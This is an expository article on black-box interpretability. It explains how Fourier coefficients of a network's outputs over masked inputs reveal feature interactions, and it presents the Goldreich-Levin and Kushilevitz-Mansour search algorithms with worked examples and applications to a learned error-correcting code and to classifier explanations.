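# Recovering a neural network's structure from its inputs and outputs alone

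## What can be learned by querying a network?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into one or more numbers. It does this through layers of simple arithmetic, and training adjusts the constants in that arithmetic (the *weights*) until the outputs are right on a large set of examples. Nobody writes down the rule that the trained network follows, so anyone who wants to know it has to recover it afterwards. Mechanistic interpretability does this by studying the network's weights and its intermediate values (the *activations*). Researchers can also choose inputs, record the outputs, and work out from these alone which parts of an input, and which combinations of parts, affect the result. The main tool for this is Fourier analysis of functions on strings of bits, which theoretical computer scientists developed for other purposes.

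Querying a closed network tells us about its function, the rule that pairs each input with an output, but networks can compute the same function in different ways. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), He, Wu and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, to track whether the number of 1s so far was even or odd. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then swapped activations between runs to find the smallest group of hidden units that carries the answer. This group had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Because all 30 networks give the same correct answers, no amount of testing on the task could have revealed these differences.

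Inspecting a network's internals does not always settle which mechanism it uses either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Even with access to every weight, they found many different sub-networks that each computed the whole function, and two different algorithms that both matched the internal states perfectly. The function has only four input-output pairs, which nobody could dispute, and they help narrow down the mechanism because any proposed mechanism has to reproduce them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that success at an input-output task does not reveal how a model carries it out, but that behaviour still constrains the hypotheses worth considering.

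### Choosing the inputs

*Query access* is the ability to choose any input and read the network's output without seeing its weights or activations. Auditors use a similar term, *black-box access*, which *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines as the ability to design inputs, query the system and analyse the outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least this much access, because repeated queries give concrete evidence about the particular system under audit.

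Black-box access is not exactly the same as query access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "black-box" for an investigator who has only inputs, outputs and other visible behaviour, typically a regulator or response team that arrives after an incident. Investigators who have only a log of past conversations cannot choose the inputs, so they lack query access. The 2024 paper on audits also counts sampling probabilities as grey-box information, one step above black-box. This matters because many of the methods for language models need a probability or a raw score and cannot work from the text of an answer alone.

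Choosing inputs can reveal far more about a network than receiving them at random, as the parity function shows. For a set $S$ of positions in a string of $n$ bits, the parity function equals +1 if an even number of the bits in $S$ are 1, and −1 if an odd number are. Suppose a network computes the parity function of an unknown $S$. Someone with query access can set a single bit to 1 and all others to 0, and the output is −1 exactly when that bit belongs to $S$. Repeating this for each bit identifies the whole set in $n$ queries.

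Random examples also work if every label is correct. Each example gives one linear equation about which bits belong to $S$. *On the Hardness of PAC-learning Stabilizer States with Noise* (2021) puts the number of examples needed at about $n$, after which Gaussian elimination solves the system. But this method fails if each label has some constant chance of being wrong. Researchers widely conjecture that the noisy problem is hard, and cryptographers rely on that conjecture.

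The noise does little harm when a learner can make queries. To find out whether bit $i$ belongs to $S$, the learner can query a random input, flip bit $i$, query again and compare the two answers. O'Donnell and Tan (2012) prove more generally, in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, that if the function agrees with a parity on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, the comparison is right with probability at least $1-2\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is below a quarter, repeating the test with fresh random inputs and taking a majority vote can make the probability of error arbitrarily small. The test needs pairs of inputs that differ only in bit $i$, and for large $n$ a random sample will almost never contain such a pair.

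The same gap appears for less artificial functions. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (Lange and Qiao, 2025) reviews the case of a function that depends on only $k$ of its $n$ input bits, when all inputs are equally likely. A learner with queries can find the function in time $\mathrm{poly}(n) \cdot 2^{O(k)}$. A learner that uses only statistics of random examples needs about $n^{k}$, up to a constant in the exponent. If learning sparse parities with noise is as hard as people believe, no other method that uses random examples does better. For $n=1000$ and $k=5$, ignoring constants, the factor $2^{O(k)}$ is 32, while $n^{k}$ is $10^{15}$.

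This advantage, however, depends on knowing the distribution of inputs. Lange and Qiao restate a 2009 result about learners that must cope with any distribution and with functions that only roughly fit the assumed class. Such a learner can learn from random examples anything it can learn with queries. Experimenters who mask parts of an input meet the condition because they choose how often each mask appears, and that choice also affects the answer they get.

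### From a sentence to a string of bits

Sentences and photographs are not strings of bits, so the usual approach is to fix one input and query the network with parts of it removed. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 published methods based on this idea and shows that each is defined by three choices: how to remove a feature, which output to study, and how to summarise the effect.

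Removal works as follows. The experimenter divides the input into $n$ features, which may be words, sentences, whole documents or patches of an image. A *mask* is then a string of $n$ bits, $m = (m_1, \dots, m_n)$. If $m_i=1$, feature $i$ stays in the input; if $m_i=0$, something neutral takes its place. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, write the masked input as

$$x_m = x \odot m + b \odot (1-m),$$

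where $x$ is the original input, $b$ is the baseline that supplies the replacements, often zero or an average over the dataset, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. In text, a placeholder token can stand in for each missing word. For images, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced the explanation method LIME, grey out "super-pixels", which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), the paper behind the rival method SHAP, describes the replacement as an average of the surrounding pixels. None of these is a true absence. A grey patch is also an image, and the network responds to it as it would to any other.

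The choice of features limits what an experimenter can learn from queries. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Sepia is a property of the whole picture, so no pattern of present and absent patches can express it, however many queries the experimenter makes.

*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) also applies the same mathematics to removing subsets of the training data and to removing internal components such as attention heads. Removing training data requires retraining the model, and removing components requires access to its internals, so someone who can only query the model is limited to masking inputs.

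The *value function*, $f(m)$, assigns each mask $m$ a single number based on the network's response to the masked input. For a classifier, this number is often the *logit* of one class, the raw score before the network converts scores into probabilities. For generated text, *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the negative log-perplexity of the model's original answer, which measures how probable that answer remains when parts of the input are removed. For a puzzle that the language model GPT-4o mini got wrong 92.1% of the time, the paper uses the logit of the answer "true". Choosing a different output changes $f$ and may change which features matter.

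A function of masks describes one input. Kang and colleagues' running example, "Her acting never fails to impress", has six words and therefore 64 masked versions, and $f$ covers only those 64 texts. If the classifier's inputs are already bits, such as the answers to a yes-or-no questionnaire, no masking is needed and the same mathematics describes the classifier over all its inputs. Covert and colleagues call the first task local interpretability and the second global interpretability. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that features that matter in one case may not matter overall, and vice versa.

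Explaining a single prediction can still prompt an investigation of the whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues explained individual predictions of a text classifier (not a neural network) that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, the influential words included "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. This raised suspicion about the classifier, but finding the cause required the training data. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the class "Atheism".

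### Writing the function as a sum of parities

However complicated the network, $f$ is now just a list of $2^n$ numbers, one for each mask. Any such list has exactly one expression as a weighted sum of parity functions, its *Fourier expansion*:

$$f(m)=\sum_{S} F(S)\,(-1)^{|S\cap m|}.$$

The sum runs over all $2^n$ sets of features, including the empty set, and $|S\cap m|$ is the number of features in $S$ that the mask keeps. The weight $F(S)$ is the *Fourier coefficient* of $S$. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) states the expansion in this 0-and-1 form. O'Donnell and Tan prove it for inputs written as +1 and −1, which changes only the notation.

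To see where the coefficients come from, multiply the parity function of $S$ by that of another set $T$. Features in both sets cancel, which leaves the parity function of the features that belong to exactly one of the two. If $S$ and $T$ differ, this product equals +1 on half of all masks and −1 on the other half, so its average is zero. If they are the same set, the product is always 1. So multiply $f$ by the parity function of $S$ and average over all masks: every term of the expansion drops out except one, and

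$$F(S)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{m} f(m)\,(-1)^{|S\cap m|}.$$

The same cancellation happens when one squares $f$ and takes the average. The result is *Parseval's identity*:

$$\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{m} f(m)^2=\sum_{S}F(S)^2.$$

The coefficient of the empty set is the mean of $f$, so the squares of all the other coefficients add up to the variance of $f$. For each nonempty set $S$, $F(S)^2$ is the part of this variance that belongs to $S$ and to no other set.

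Suppose we vary only two words in a sentence, "never" and "fails", and the logit for positive sentiment is 0 with both removed, −1 with only one present, and +2 with both present. These numbers are invented for simplicity. In the example of Kang and colleagues, removing "never" from the sentence turns a positive score negative. The table lists the four masks, and its last column shows an additive model, explained below.

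| "never" | "fails" | logit $f$ | parity of {never} | parity of {fails} | parity of {never, fails} | best additive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | +2 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

Each coefficient is the average of the logit column after multiplication by the matching parity column:

- $F(\emptyset) = (0 - 1 - 1 + 2)/4 = 0$
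- $F(\{\text{never}\}) = (0 + 1 - 1 - 2)/4 = -0.5$
- $F(\{\text{fails}\}) = (0 - 1 + 1 - 2)/4 = -0.5$
- $F(\{\text{never, fails}\}) = (0 + 1 + 1 + 2)/4 = 1$

The squares add up to $0 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.5$. The mean square of $f$ is $(0+1+1+4)/4$, also 1.5, as Parseval's identity requires. The mean of $f$ is zero, so its variance is also 1.5.

The parity function for a single word equals −1 when the word is present, so a negative coefficient means that keeping the word *raises* the logit on average. For example, adding "never" lowers the logit by 1 when "fails" is absent and raises it by 3 when "fails" is present. The average change is +1, which is $-2$ times the coefficient on "never".

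How much would be lost by scoring each word separately? A simpler function that someone fits to the network's answers and reads in its place is a *surrogate*, and the usual test of a surrogate $\hat f$ is its *faithfulness*, the share of the variance of $f$ over random masks that it reproduces:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_m (\hat f(m)-f(m))^2}{\sum_m (f(m)-\bar f)^2},$$

where $\bar f$ is the mean of $f$. A perfect surrogate scores 1, and one that always returns the mean scores 0.

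An additive surrogate has only a constant and one term per word. By Parseval's identity, the best one keeps the true coefficients of those terms, so it captures $0.25+0.25=0.5$ of the variance of 1.5, or one third. The remaining two thirds comes from the pair's term, which is an *interaction*, an effect of the two words together that is not the sum of their separate effects.

The best additive model is also misleading about the individual words. Its values in the table start at −1 and rise by 1 for each word present, so "never" and "fails" both seem positive, although each lowers the score when it appears alone. Kang and colleagues report the same fault in methods that score features one at a time, including SHAP and LIME. These methods' scores differ in detail from Fourier coefficients, but they also assign positive sentiment to both words and miss the double negative.

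Parseval's identity also implies that the best surrogate with a limited number of terms is the one that keeps the largest coefficients. A function is *sparse* if a few coefficients approximate it well. The *degree* of a coefficient is the number of features in its set, and a function is *low-degree* if its large coefficients belong to small sets. Sparse and low-degree are different properties. The parity of all $n$ features has only one nonzero coefficient, but that coefficient has degree $n$. A weighted sum of all $n$ features, with no weight equal to zero, has degree 1 but has $n$ nonzero coefficients besides the constant.

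O'Donnell and Tan use the majority vote of three bits as their first example. In the sign convention above, the function that equals +1 when at least two of three features are present, and −1 otherwise, has coefficients of −0.5 on each feature and +0.5 on all three together. An additive surrogate would therefore reach a faithfulness of three quarters. It would score zero on the parity of two or more features, because none of that function's variance lies in single features.

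Computing $R^2$ over every mask is infeasible for long inputs, so Kang and colleagues estimate it on 10,000 random test masks for each input. A typical random mask removes about half of the features. A high score therefore means that the surrogate predicts the network well on texts with about half their words missing. How well it predicts the network when only a few words are missing is an open question in each case.

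### Why nobody computes all the coefficients

For the six-word sentence, it is easy to query all 64 masks and apply the formula 64 times, which gives a complete description of $f$. With 20 features there are about a million masks. With 1,000, a modest word count for a document, there are about $10^{301}$, and the formula for even one coefficient averages over all of them.

However, a single coefficient is an average that can be estimated from a small random sample. Rubinfeld and Lou (2026), in the MIT lecture notes *Randomness and Computation*, state that $O(\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta})$ random inputs are enough to estimate it to within $\gamma$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. This sample size does not depend on the number of features. If $f$ lies between −1 and +1, then by Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from the true one) about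 1,060 random masks are enough to estimate one coefficient to within 0.1 with 99% confidence.

The same masks can be used to estimate every other coefficient, since only the signs in the average change. Getting all $2^{1000}$ estimates within 0.1 at once, again with 99% confidence, takes only about 140,000 masks. Making that many queries is demanding but possible, but computing some $10^{301}$ averages to find which coefficients are large is not.

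Considering only small sets of features narrows the search, but the number of candidates still grows quickly with set size. Among 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, about 166 million triples and about $8\times10^{12}$ sets of five. Karakaya and Ercetin measure the size of an explanation as the logarithm of the number of candidate sets, and they treat each masked evaluation as providing a limited number of bits towards it. By that measure, an explanation that names one set of five is only about 43 bits long, but it is hard to find. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) say in *ProxySPEX* that SPEX, the method of Kang and colleagues, needs tens of thousands of model runs for about 1,000 features, which is fewer than the number of pairs.

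In a later lecture of the same MIT course, Rubinfeld and Peng (2026) note that trying every set takes time at least on the order of $2^n$, and that nobody knows an efficient way to find the large coefficients from uniformly random samples alone. They then describe an algorithm that chooses its own queries.

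## How can a few large coefficients be found among exponentially many?

The algorithm in Rubinfeld and Peng's lecture divides the $2^n$ sets of features into large groups. For each group, it estimates the sum of the squared coefficients and discards the group if that sum is too small to include a large coefficient. Otherwise it splits the group in two and repeats. This works because a modest number of queries is enough to estimate the sum for a whole group, even one with $2^{999}$ members, without estimating any coefficient separately.

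The method comes from cryptography. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert. In *A Hard-Core Predicate for all One-Way Functions* (1989), Goldreich and Levin proved that one bit of information about the input, the parity of a random subset of its bits, stays hard to guess even for someone who sees the output. If a program could guess these parities better than chance, it would be a noisy parity function whose hidden set is the secret input, and anyone able to query it could recover that input and so invert the function.

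Galbraith, Laity and Shani remark in *Finding Significant Fourier Coefficients* (2016) that the 1989 paper does not clearly describe the learning algorithm. Kushilevitz and Mansour restated the algorithm in terms of Fourier coefficients in *Learning Decision Trees Using the Fourier Spectrum* (1993, first published in 1991), and were the first to treat functions with several large coefficients explicitly.

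If $f$ takes only the values +1 and −1, its coefficient on $S$ is twice the share of masks on which it agrees with the parity of $S$, minus 1. *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* uses this relation to describe the algorithm as a search for every parity that agrees with $f$ noticeably more than half the time. The simple test of flipping one bit and comparing answers works only if the parity agrees with $f$ on more than three quarters of masks, a coefficient above 0.5. Below that level, several parities can fit $f$ equally well, and the test cannot distinguish them.

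### Grouping the sets by their first features

Write $\chi_S(m)=(-1)^{|S\cap m|}$ for the parity function of $S$, and call a coefficient *heavy* if $|F(S)|\ge\theta$ for a threshold $\theta$ that the experimenter chooses. The algorithm goes through the features in a fixed order and asks of each one whether it belongs to $S$. After $k$ such decisions we know which of the first $k$ features $S$ contains. Call this part $A$. The group consists of the $2^{n-k}$ sets that begin this way, and its *weight* is

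$$W(k,A)=\sum_{T\subseteq\{k+1,\dots,n\}}F(A\cup T)^2.$$

A group that contains a heavy coefficient has a weight of at least $\theta^2$, so it is safe to discard any group that weighs less.

Take the function $f = 0.1 + 0.3\,\chi_{\{2\}} + 0.6\,\chi_{\{1,3\}}$ on three features, with $\theta = 0.5$, so $\theta^2 = 0.25$. Suppose for now that we know all the weights exactly.

| Decisions so far | Sets in the group | Weight | Outcome |
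|---|---|---|---|
| none | all eight | 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.46 | split |
| 1 out | ∅, {2}, {3}, {2,3} | 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 | discard |
| 1 in | {1}, {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,2,3} | 0.36 | split |
| 1 in, 2 out | {1}, {1,3} | 0.36 | split |
| 1 in, 2 in | {1,2}, {1,2,3} | 0 | discard |
| 1 in, 2 out, 3 out | {1} | 0 | discard |
| 1 in, 2 out, 3 in | {1,3} | 0.36 | report |

The search returns {1,3}, the only heavy set. With a threshold of 0.25, it would also have kept the group without feature 1 and found {2}.

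Feature 1 has no effect of its own here because its coefficient is zero. But the search keeps it, because the weight of the group "1 in" covers every set that contains feature 1, including the pair {1,3}. A method that scores features one at a time would drop feature 1.

With three features, this search saves almost nothing, because it examines seven groups instead of eight sets. If we add 997 features that have no effect on the output, one group survives and splits into two at each further level, so the search examines 2,001 groups instead of $2^{1000}$ sets.

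### Estimating a weight from pairs of queries

The weight of a group is a sum over exponentially many unknown coefficients, so we need another way to compute it. Write each mask as $m=(u,v)$, where $u$ is the first $k$ bits and $v$ is the rest. Fix $v$, and average over all $u$ the output multiplied by the parity of $A$:

$$g(v)=\mathbb{E}_u\left[f(u,v)\,\chi_A(u)\right].$$

Now replace $f$ by its Fourier expansion. A term for the set $B\cup T$, with $B$ among the first $k$ features and $T$ among the others, splits into the product $\chi_B(u)\,\chi_T(v)$. The average of $\chi_B(u)\,\chi_A(u)$ over all $u$ is 1 if $B=A$ and 0 otherwise. Only the terms that begin with $A$ are left:

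$$g(v)=\sum_{T}F(A\cup T)\,\chi_T(v).$$

So $g$ is a function of the remaining features, and its Fourier coefficients are the coefficients in the group. By Parseval's identity, the average of $g(v)^2$ over all $v$ is the weight $W(k,A)$.

One obstacle remains. Each value $g(v)$ is itself an average, and we need its square. The square of an average equals the average of a product of two independent draws, so we can draw $u$ twice:

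$$W(k,A)=\mathbb{E}_{v,u,u'}\left[f(u,v)\,f(u',v)\,\chi_A(u)\,\chi_A(u')\right].$$

The experimenter draws a random suffix $v$ and two independent random prefixes $u$ and $u'$, queries both masks and multiplies the two answers. If $u$ and $u'$ have different parities on $A$, the experimenter flips the product's sign. The average of many such products estimates the weight.

We can check this on the example with $k=1$. Let $v$ remove features 2 and 3. Then $f$ is 1.0 if the mask also removes feature 1, and −0.2 if the mask keeps it. The four equally likely pairs of values have products 1.0, 0.04, −0.2 and −0.2. For the group "1 in", the products of the two mixed pairs change sign, so the average is $(1.0+0.04+0.2+0.2)/4=0.36$. For "1 out", no signs change, and the average is 0.16. If $v$ keeps feature 2, the average for "1 out" becomes 0.04 and the average for "1 in" stays at 0.36. Averaging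 over the suffixes gives 0.36 for "1 in" and 0.10 for "1 out", as in the table.

The same answers served both groups with only the signs changed, so one batch of pairs is enough for every group at a given level, however many there are. The experimenter still has to choose the queries, but can choose them all before seeing any answers, because the pairs do not depend on which groups have survived.

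### Why few groups survive

If $f$ always lies between −1 and +1, its squared coefficients sum to at most 1 by Parseval's identity. The groups at one level have no sets in common, so their weights also sum to at most 1, and at most $1/\theta^2$ of them can have weight $\theta^2$ or more. This bound is the same at every level, no matter how many groups the level contains.

The weights can only be estimated, which raises the number of groups the search may examine by a constant factor. Rubinfeld and Peng estimate each weight to within $\theta^2/4$ and keep a group if the estimate is at least $3\theta^2/4$. A group with a heavy coefficient always passes, and any group that passes has weight at least $\theta^2/2$. So at most $2/\theta^2$ groups survive per level, and the search examines at most about $4n/\theta^2$ groups in total. For 1,000 features and a threshold of 0.1, that is 400,000 groups.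 In the worked example, the cutoff is about 0.19 and the error is at most about 0.06, so the search makes the same decisions as it would with exact weights.

Some groups will pass the test without containing a heavy coefficient. For example, thirty coefficients of 0.1 give a group a weight of 0.3, which is enough to pass at $\theta=0.5$. The search keeps splitting such a group until its pieces are too light to pass, which takes extra computation but adds no false coefficients to the result.

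With high probability, the list contains every set whose coefficient has absolute value at least $\theta$, and no set whose coefficient has absolute value below $\theta/2$. The number of queries is polynomial in $n$ and $1/\theta$ and does not depend on the degree of the coefficients, so finding a parity of 50 features takes no more queries than finding a single feature.

The argument also applies to outputs such as logits, since it only needs $f$ to be bounded, but the work required grows with the range of $f$. Galbraith and colleagues bound the effect of wrong answers. If 5% of the answers from a function with values ±1 are wrong, no coefficient changes by more than 0.1.

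"Polynomial" can still be a very large number. To estimate a weight to within $\theta^2/4$, the sample has to grow as $1/\theta^4$, and Yaroslavtsev, in *Learning and Fourier Analysis*, puts it at $O(\theta^{-4}\log(n/\theta))$ for each estimate. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, work out an exact count for classifiers with outputs ±1. For $n$ binary features and a probability of failure of at most $\delta$, with one shared batch per level, it is

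$$(2n+1)\left\lceil 8\ln\frac{16n}{\theta^2\delta}\right\rceil\left\lceil\frac{64}{\theta^4}\right\rceil .$$

For 1,000 features and $\delta=0.1$, this comes to about 220 million queries at $\theta=0.5$ and 170 billion at $\theta=0.1$, though far fewer are often enough in practice. With unlimited computation, the 140,000 or so random masks mentioned earlier would be enough for an accuracy of 0.1. Goldreich-Levin makes the computation feasible but needs many more queries. That is practical for a small classifier that answers millions of queries a second, but not for a large language model, so researchers use specially designed masks for language models instead.

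### Decision trees

Kushilevitz and Mansour developed their version to learn decision trees. A decision tree checks one feature at a time, follows the matching branch, and ends at a leaf that holds the output. The relevant property is the sum of the absolute values of the tree's Fourier coefficients, $L=\sum_S|F(S)|$.

An input reaches a given leaf only if every check along the path has a particular result, so each leaf corresponds to an AND of conditions. An AND of $j$ conditions has $2^j$ coefficients of size $2^{-j}$, so their absolute values add up to 1. A tree with outputs ±1 is a sum of these ANDs, one per leaf, each with a plus or minus sign. If the tree has $s$ leaves, then $L$ is at most $s$.

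A small $L$ forces the function to be sparse. The lecture notes *Kushilevitz-Mansour algorithm for learning decision trees* prove this in two steps. First, at most $L^2/\varepsilon$ coefficients can have an absolute value of $\varepsilon/L$ or more, since otherwise these alone would add up to more than $L$. Second, the squares of all the smaller coefficients add up to at most

$$\max|F(S)|\cdot\sum|F(S)|\le\frac{\varepsilon}{L}\cdot L=\varepsilon .$$

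Dropping the small coefficients therefore adds at most $\varepsilon$ to the mean squared error. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, a tree with ten leaves has at most 1,000 coefficients of size 0.01 or more, and these approximate the tree with a mean squared error of at most 0.1, however many features there are.

The procedure runs the search with $\theta=\varepsilon/L$, estimates the coefficients of the sets it returns, adds up the terms and takes the sign of the result. Apart from estimation error, the sign is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The number of queries is polynomial in $n$, $s$ and $1/\varepsilon$. Rubinfeld and Peng note that every nonzero coefficient of a tree of depth $d$ is at least $2^{-d}$ in absolute value, so a low enough threshold recovers the tree's function exactly.

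The theorem applies to any network whose function has a small $L$, whatever its internal structure. But the theorem is no reason to expect a trained network to have a small $L$, and some functions are as far from having one as possible. For a *bent function*, every coefficient has the same size, $2^{-n/2}$. With 100 inputs that is about $10^{-15}$, so the search returns an empty list at any practical threshold $\theta$. An empty list still rules out any parity that agrees with $f$ on more than a share $(1+\theta)/2$ of inputs.

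### What random examples can do instead

The pair estimator needs query access. At the first level, for instance, the two masks in a pair can differ only in the first bit, and random samples almost never contain such pairs.

An efficient algorithm for random examples is unlikely to exist, because it would also solve *learning parity with noise*, a problem whose difficulty cryptographers rely on. Galbraith and colleagues point out that this problem is a search for a heavy coefficient. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the noisy function still has a coefficient of $1-2\times0.1=0.8$ on the hidden set, so anyone who could find heavy coefficients from random examples could find that set. Nobody has proved that the problem is hard, but part of the evidence is its close relation to decoding a random linear code, for which no efficient algorithm is known either.

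Random examples are much more useful for checking the coefficient of a set that someone has already named. It is harder to check that a list includes every set with a heavy coefficient. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* gives a protocol for this between a verifier with only random examples and an untrusted prover with query access. The verifier gets a list that includes all the heavy coefficients, and the number of examples it needs depends on the threshold but not on $n$. A dishonest prover can make the verifier reject, but is very unlikely to make it accept a bad list.

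Random examples are also enough, without a search, if we know in advance which sets to look at. The *low-degree algorithm*, which Linial, Mansour and Nisan published in 1989, estimates the coefficient of every set of up to $k$ features from one random sample and adds up the resulting terms. Its accuracy depends on how much of the function's weight lies on these small sets, and for several classes of functions most of it does. According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), Linial, Mansour and Nisan showed that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with polynomial size and a constant number of layers have almost all their weight on sets of size at most a power of $\log n$.

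The number of estimates grows roughly as $n^k$ and reaches 167 million for 1,000 features and $k=3$. For decision trees with $s$ leaves, Yaroslavtsev gives $k=O((\log s)/\varepsilon)$, so the running time is $n^{O((\log s)/\varepsilon)}$. With queries, it is polynomial in $n$, $s$ and $1/\varepsilon$. *Three lectures on Fourier analysis and learning theory* (2024) presents an improvement by Eskenazis and Ivanisvili that needs fewer examples but is otherwise almost the same and still goes through all the small sets.

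Goldreich-Levin suits functions that a few strong terms dominate, while the low-degree algorithm suits functions in which many features contribute a little each. A parity of five features has no weight on sets of three or fewer, so the low-degree algorithm with $k=3$ would return a constant, whereas Goldreich-Levin finds the parity immediately. In the majority vote of 1,001 features, each feature has a coefficient of only about 0.025, but together these account for almost two thirds of the variance. The low-degree algorithm with $k=1$ estimates all of them from one random sample. Goldreich-Levin would have to set its threshold at about 0.025 and estimate weights to within 0.00016, which by Hoeffding's inequality takes hundreds of millions of pairs at every level.

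### A learned error-correcting code

Goldreich-Levin has a long history in theory, but Devroye, Mulgund and colleagues (2023) found few practical implementations of it. In *Interpreting Training Aspects of Deep-Learned Error-Correcting Codes*, they applied it to TurboAE, a neural network that learns its own error-correcting code. Such a code adds redundant bits to a message so that a receiver can reconstruct the message after noise has corrupted some of the bits. TurboAE's encoder consists of three convolutional networks, or blocks. In the version they studied, each block turns a 100-bit message into another 100 bits, so a single output bit is a function from 100 bits to ±1, and the network's inputs need no masking.

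The architecture implies that each output bit depends on only five neighbouring input bits. The researchers did not give the algorithm this information and let it search through all 100. For one randomly chosen output bit of each block, at position $j$, it found the following:

| Block | Input positions in the set | Coefficient | Queries per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $j-2,\ j-1,\ j,\ j+1,\ j+2$ | −0.81 | 200 |
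| 2 | $j-2,\ j-1,\ j,\ j+2$ | 1.0 | 25 |
| 3 | $j-1,\ j+1,\ j+2$ | 0.50 | 800 |
| 3 | $j-1,\ j,\ j+1,\ j+2$ | −0.50 | 800 |
| 3 | $j-2,\ j-1,\ j+1,\ j+2$ | −0.50 | 800 |
| 3 | $j-2,\ j-1,\ j,\ j+1,\ j+2$ | −0.50 | 800 |

Block 2 is a parity of four bits. Block 1 is close to the negative of a parity of five bits and agrees with it on about 90% of inputs. Block 3 is a weighted sum of four parities. The squares of their coefficients add up to 1, so there are no other terms. All four parities include the bits at $j-1$, $j+1$ and $j+2$. Taking out the parity of those three bits leaves a factor that depends only on the bits at $j-2$ and $j$. This factor is −1 for one of their four combinations and +1 for the other three. The complete rule for block 3's output bit in the trained network, found from queries alone, is therefore to compute the parity of three bits and reverse it in one case out of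 four.

This was a favourable test, though. A function that depends on only five bits has at most 32 nonzero coefficients out of $2^{100}$ possible ones, so it is certain to be sparse. The researchers also knew the right answer from earlier work. They chose the threshold for each block by a heuristic, and the query numbers in the table are the smallest that still gave the correct result. Someone who did not know the answer would not have known to stop there. Devroye and colleagues leave open how to choose the threshold and the number of queries.

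They also followed the coefficients during training. At the start, the largest ones almost always belonged to single bits. Later, the largest belonged to parities of more bits. When they retrained the network from scratch, a few coefficients again dominated almost every time. In the examples they show, at most five of the 32 coefficients held 95% of the total weight.

### Which features settle a classifier's answer?

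Koriche and Bounia instead use the same search to find a small set $K$ of features that largely determines a classifier's output. To measure how well $K$ does this, they draw a random input $x$, then a second input $z$ that agrees with $x$ on $K$ and is random elsewhere. The error of $K$ is the probability that the classifier gives $x$ and $z$ different labels. If the error is zero, the features in $K$ fully determine the label.

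The error has a simple expression in Fourier coefficients. With labels ±1, the product $f(x)f(z)$ is 1 when the labels agree and −1 when they differ, so the error is $\frac12(1-\mathbb{E}[f(x)f(z)])$. Now hold $x$ fixed and average $f(z)$ over the features outside $K$. Every term that involves one of those features averages to zero, and the terms for subsets of $K$ remain. Multiplying by $f(x)$ and averaging over $x$ then turns each remaining term into a squared coefficient:

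$$\text{error}(K)=\frac{1-W}{2},\qquad W=\sum_{S\subseteq K}F(S)^2 .$$

In the earlier example of a majority vote of three features, the four nonzero coefficients all have size 0.5. Knowing one feature gives $W=0.25$ and an error of 0.375. Knowing two reduces the error to 0.25, and knowing all three reduces it to zero. The best $K$ of a given size is the one whose subsets have the most total weight, and the large coefficients are enough to find it approximately.

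Koriche and Bounia's method, the *spectral explainer*, therefore runs the search, discards features that contribute little weight to the small sets, and then tries every combination of up to $k$ of the remaining features. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error of the resulting set is within a chosen margin $\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

The inputs here are rows of a table, such as loan applications, so a uniform distribution over bits would be unrealistic. The researchers assume a *product distribution*, in which each feature has its own frequencies but the features are independent of one another. If a binary feature equals 1 with probability $p$, the right replacement for its parity function is

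$$\frac{x_i-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}},$$

which has mean 0 and variance 1. *Learning and Smoothed Analysis* (2009) sets out this version of the Fourier expansion, with products of these functions in place of parities. The pair estimator carries over, because its derivation only used the fact that different basis functions average to zero when multiplied together.

Koriche and Bounia extend the search to features with more than two values. A feature with $c$ values needs $c$ basis functions, including the constant, so each group splits into $c$ parts instead of two. A few draws of a rare value can distort an average, because a value with a probability of 1% can make a basis function as large as 10. To limit this distortion, Koriche and Bounia divide the sample into blocks, average within each block and take the median of these averages.

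They compare the spectral explainer with greedy selection, which starts from the empty set and repeatedly adds whichever feature reduces the error most. To show where greedy selection fails, they constructed a function called the *Synergy Trap*. Its output is +1 if a certain feature $i^*$ equals 1, and otherwise the parity of a hidden set $S$ of other features. The coefficients of the empty set, $\{i^*\}$, $S$ and $S\cup\{i^*\}$ each have size 0.5, and all others are zero.

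The identity gives the error for every set. The empty set has an error of 3/8, and $\{i^*\}$ lowers it to 1/4. Adding some but not all of the features in $S$ does not change the error, because no coefficient belongs to a partial set. Adding all of them reduces the error to zero. Greedy selection takes $i^*$ first, then stops because no other single feature lowers the error. In tests with 16 features, it ended with an error of 1/4 in 28 of the 30 runs in which $S$ had at least two members. The spectral explainer found the complete set in all 40 runs. On plain hidden parities, it succeeded in all 130 runs, whereas greedy selection succeeded in 7 of the 120 that involved two or more features.

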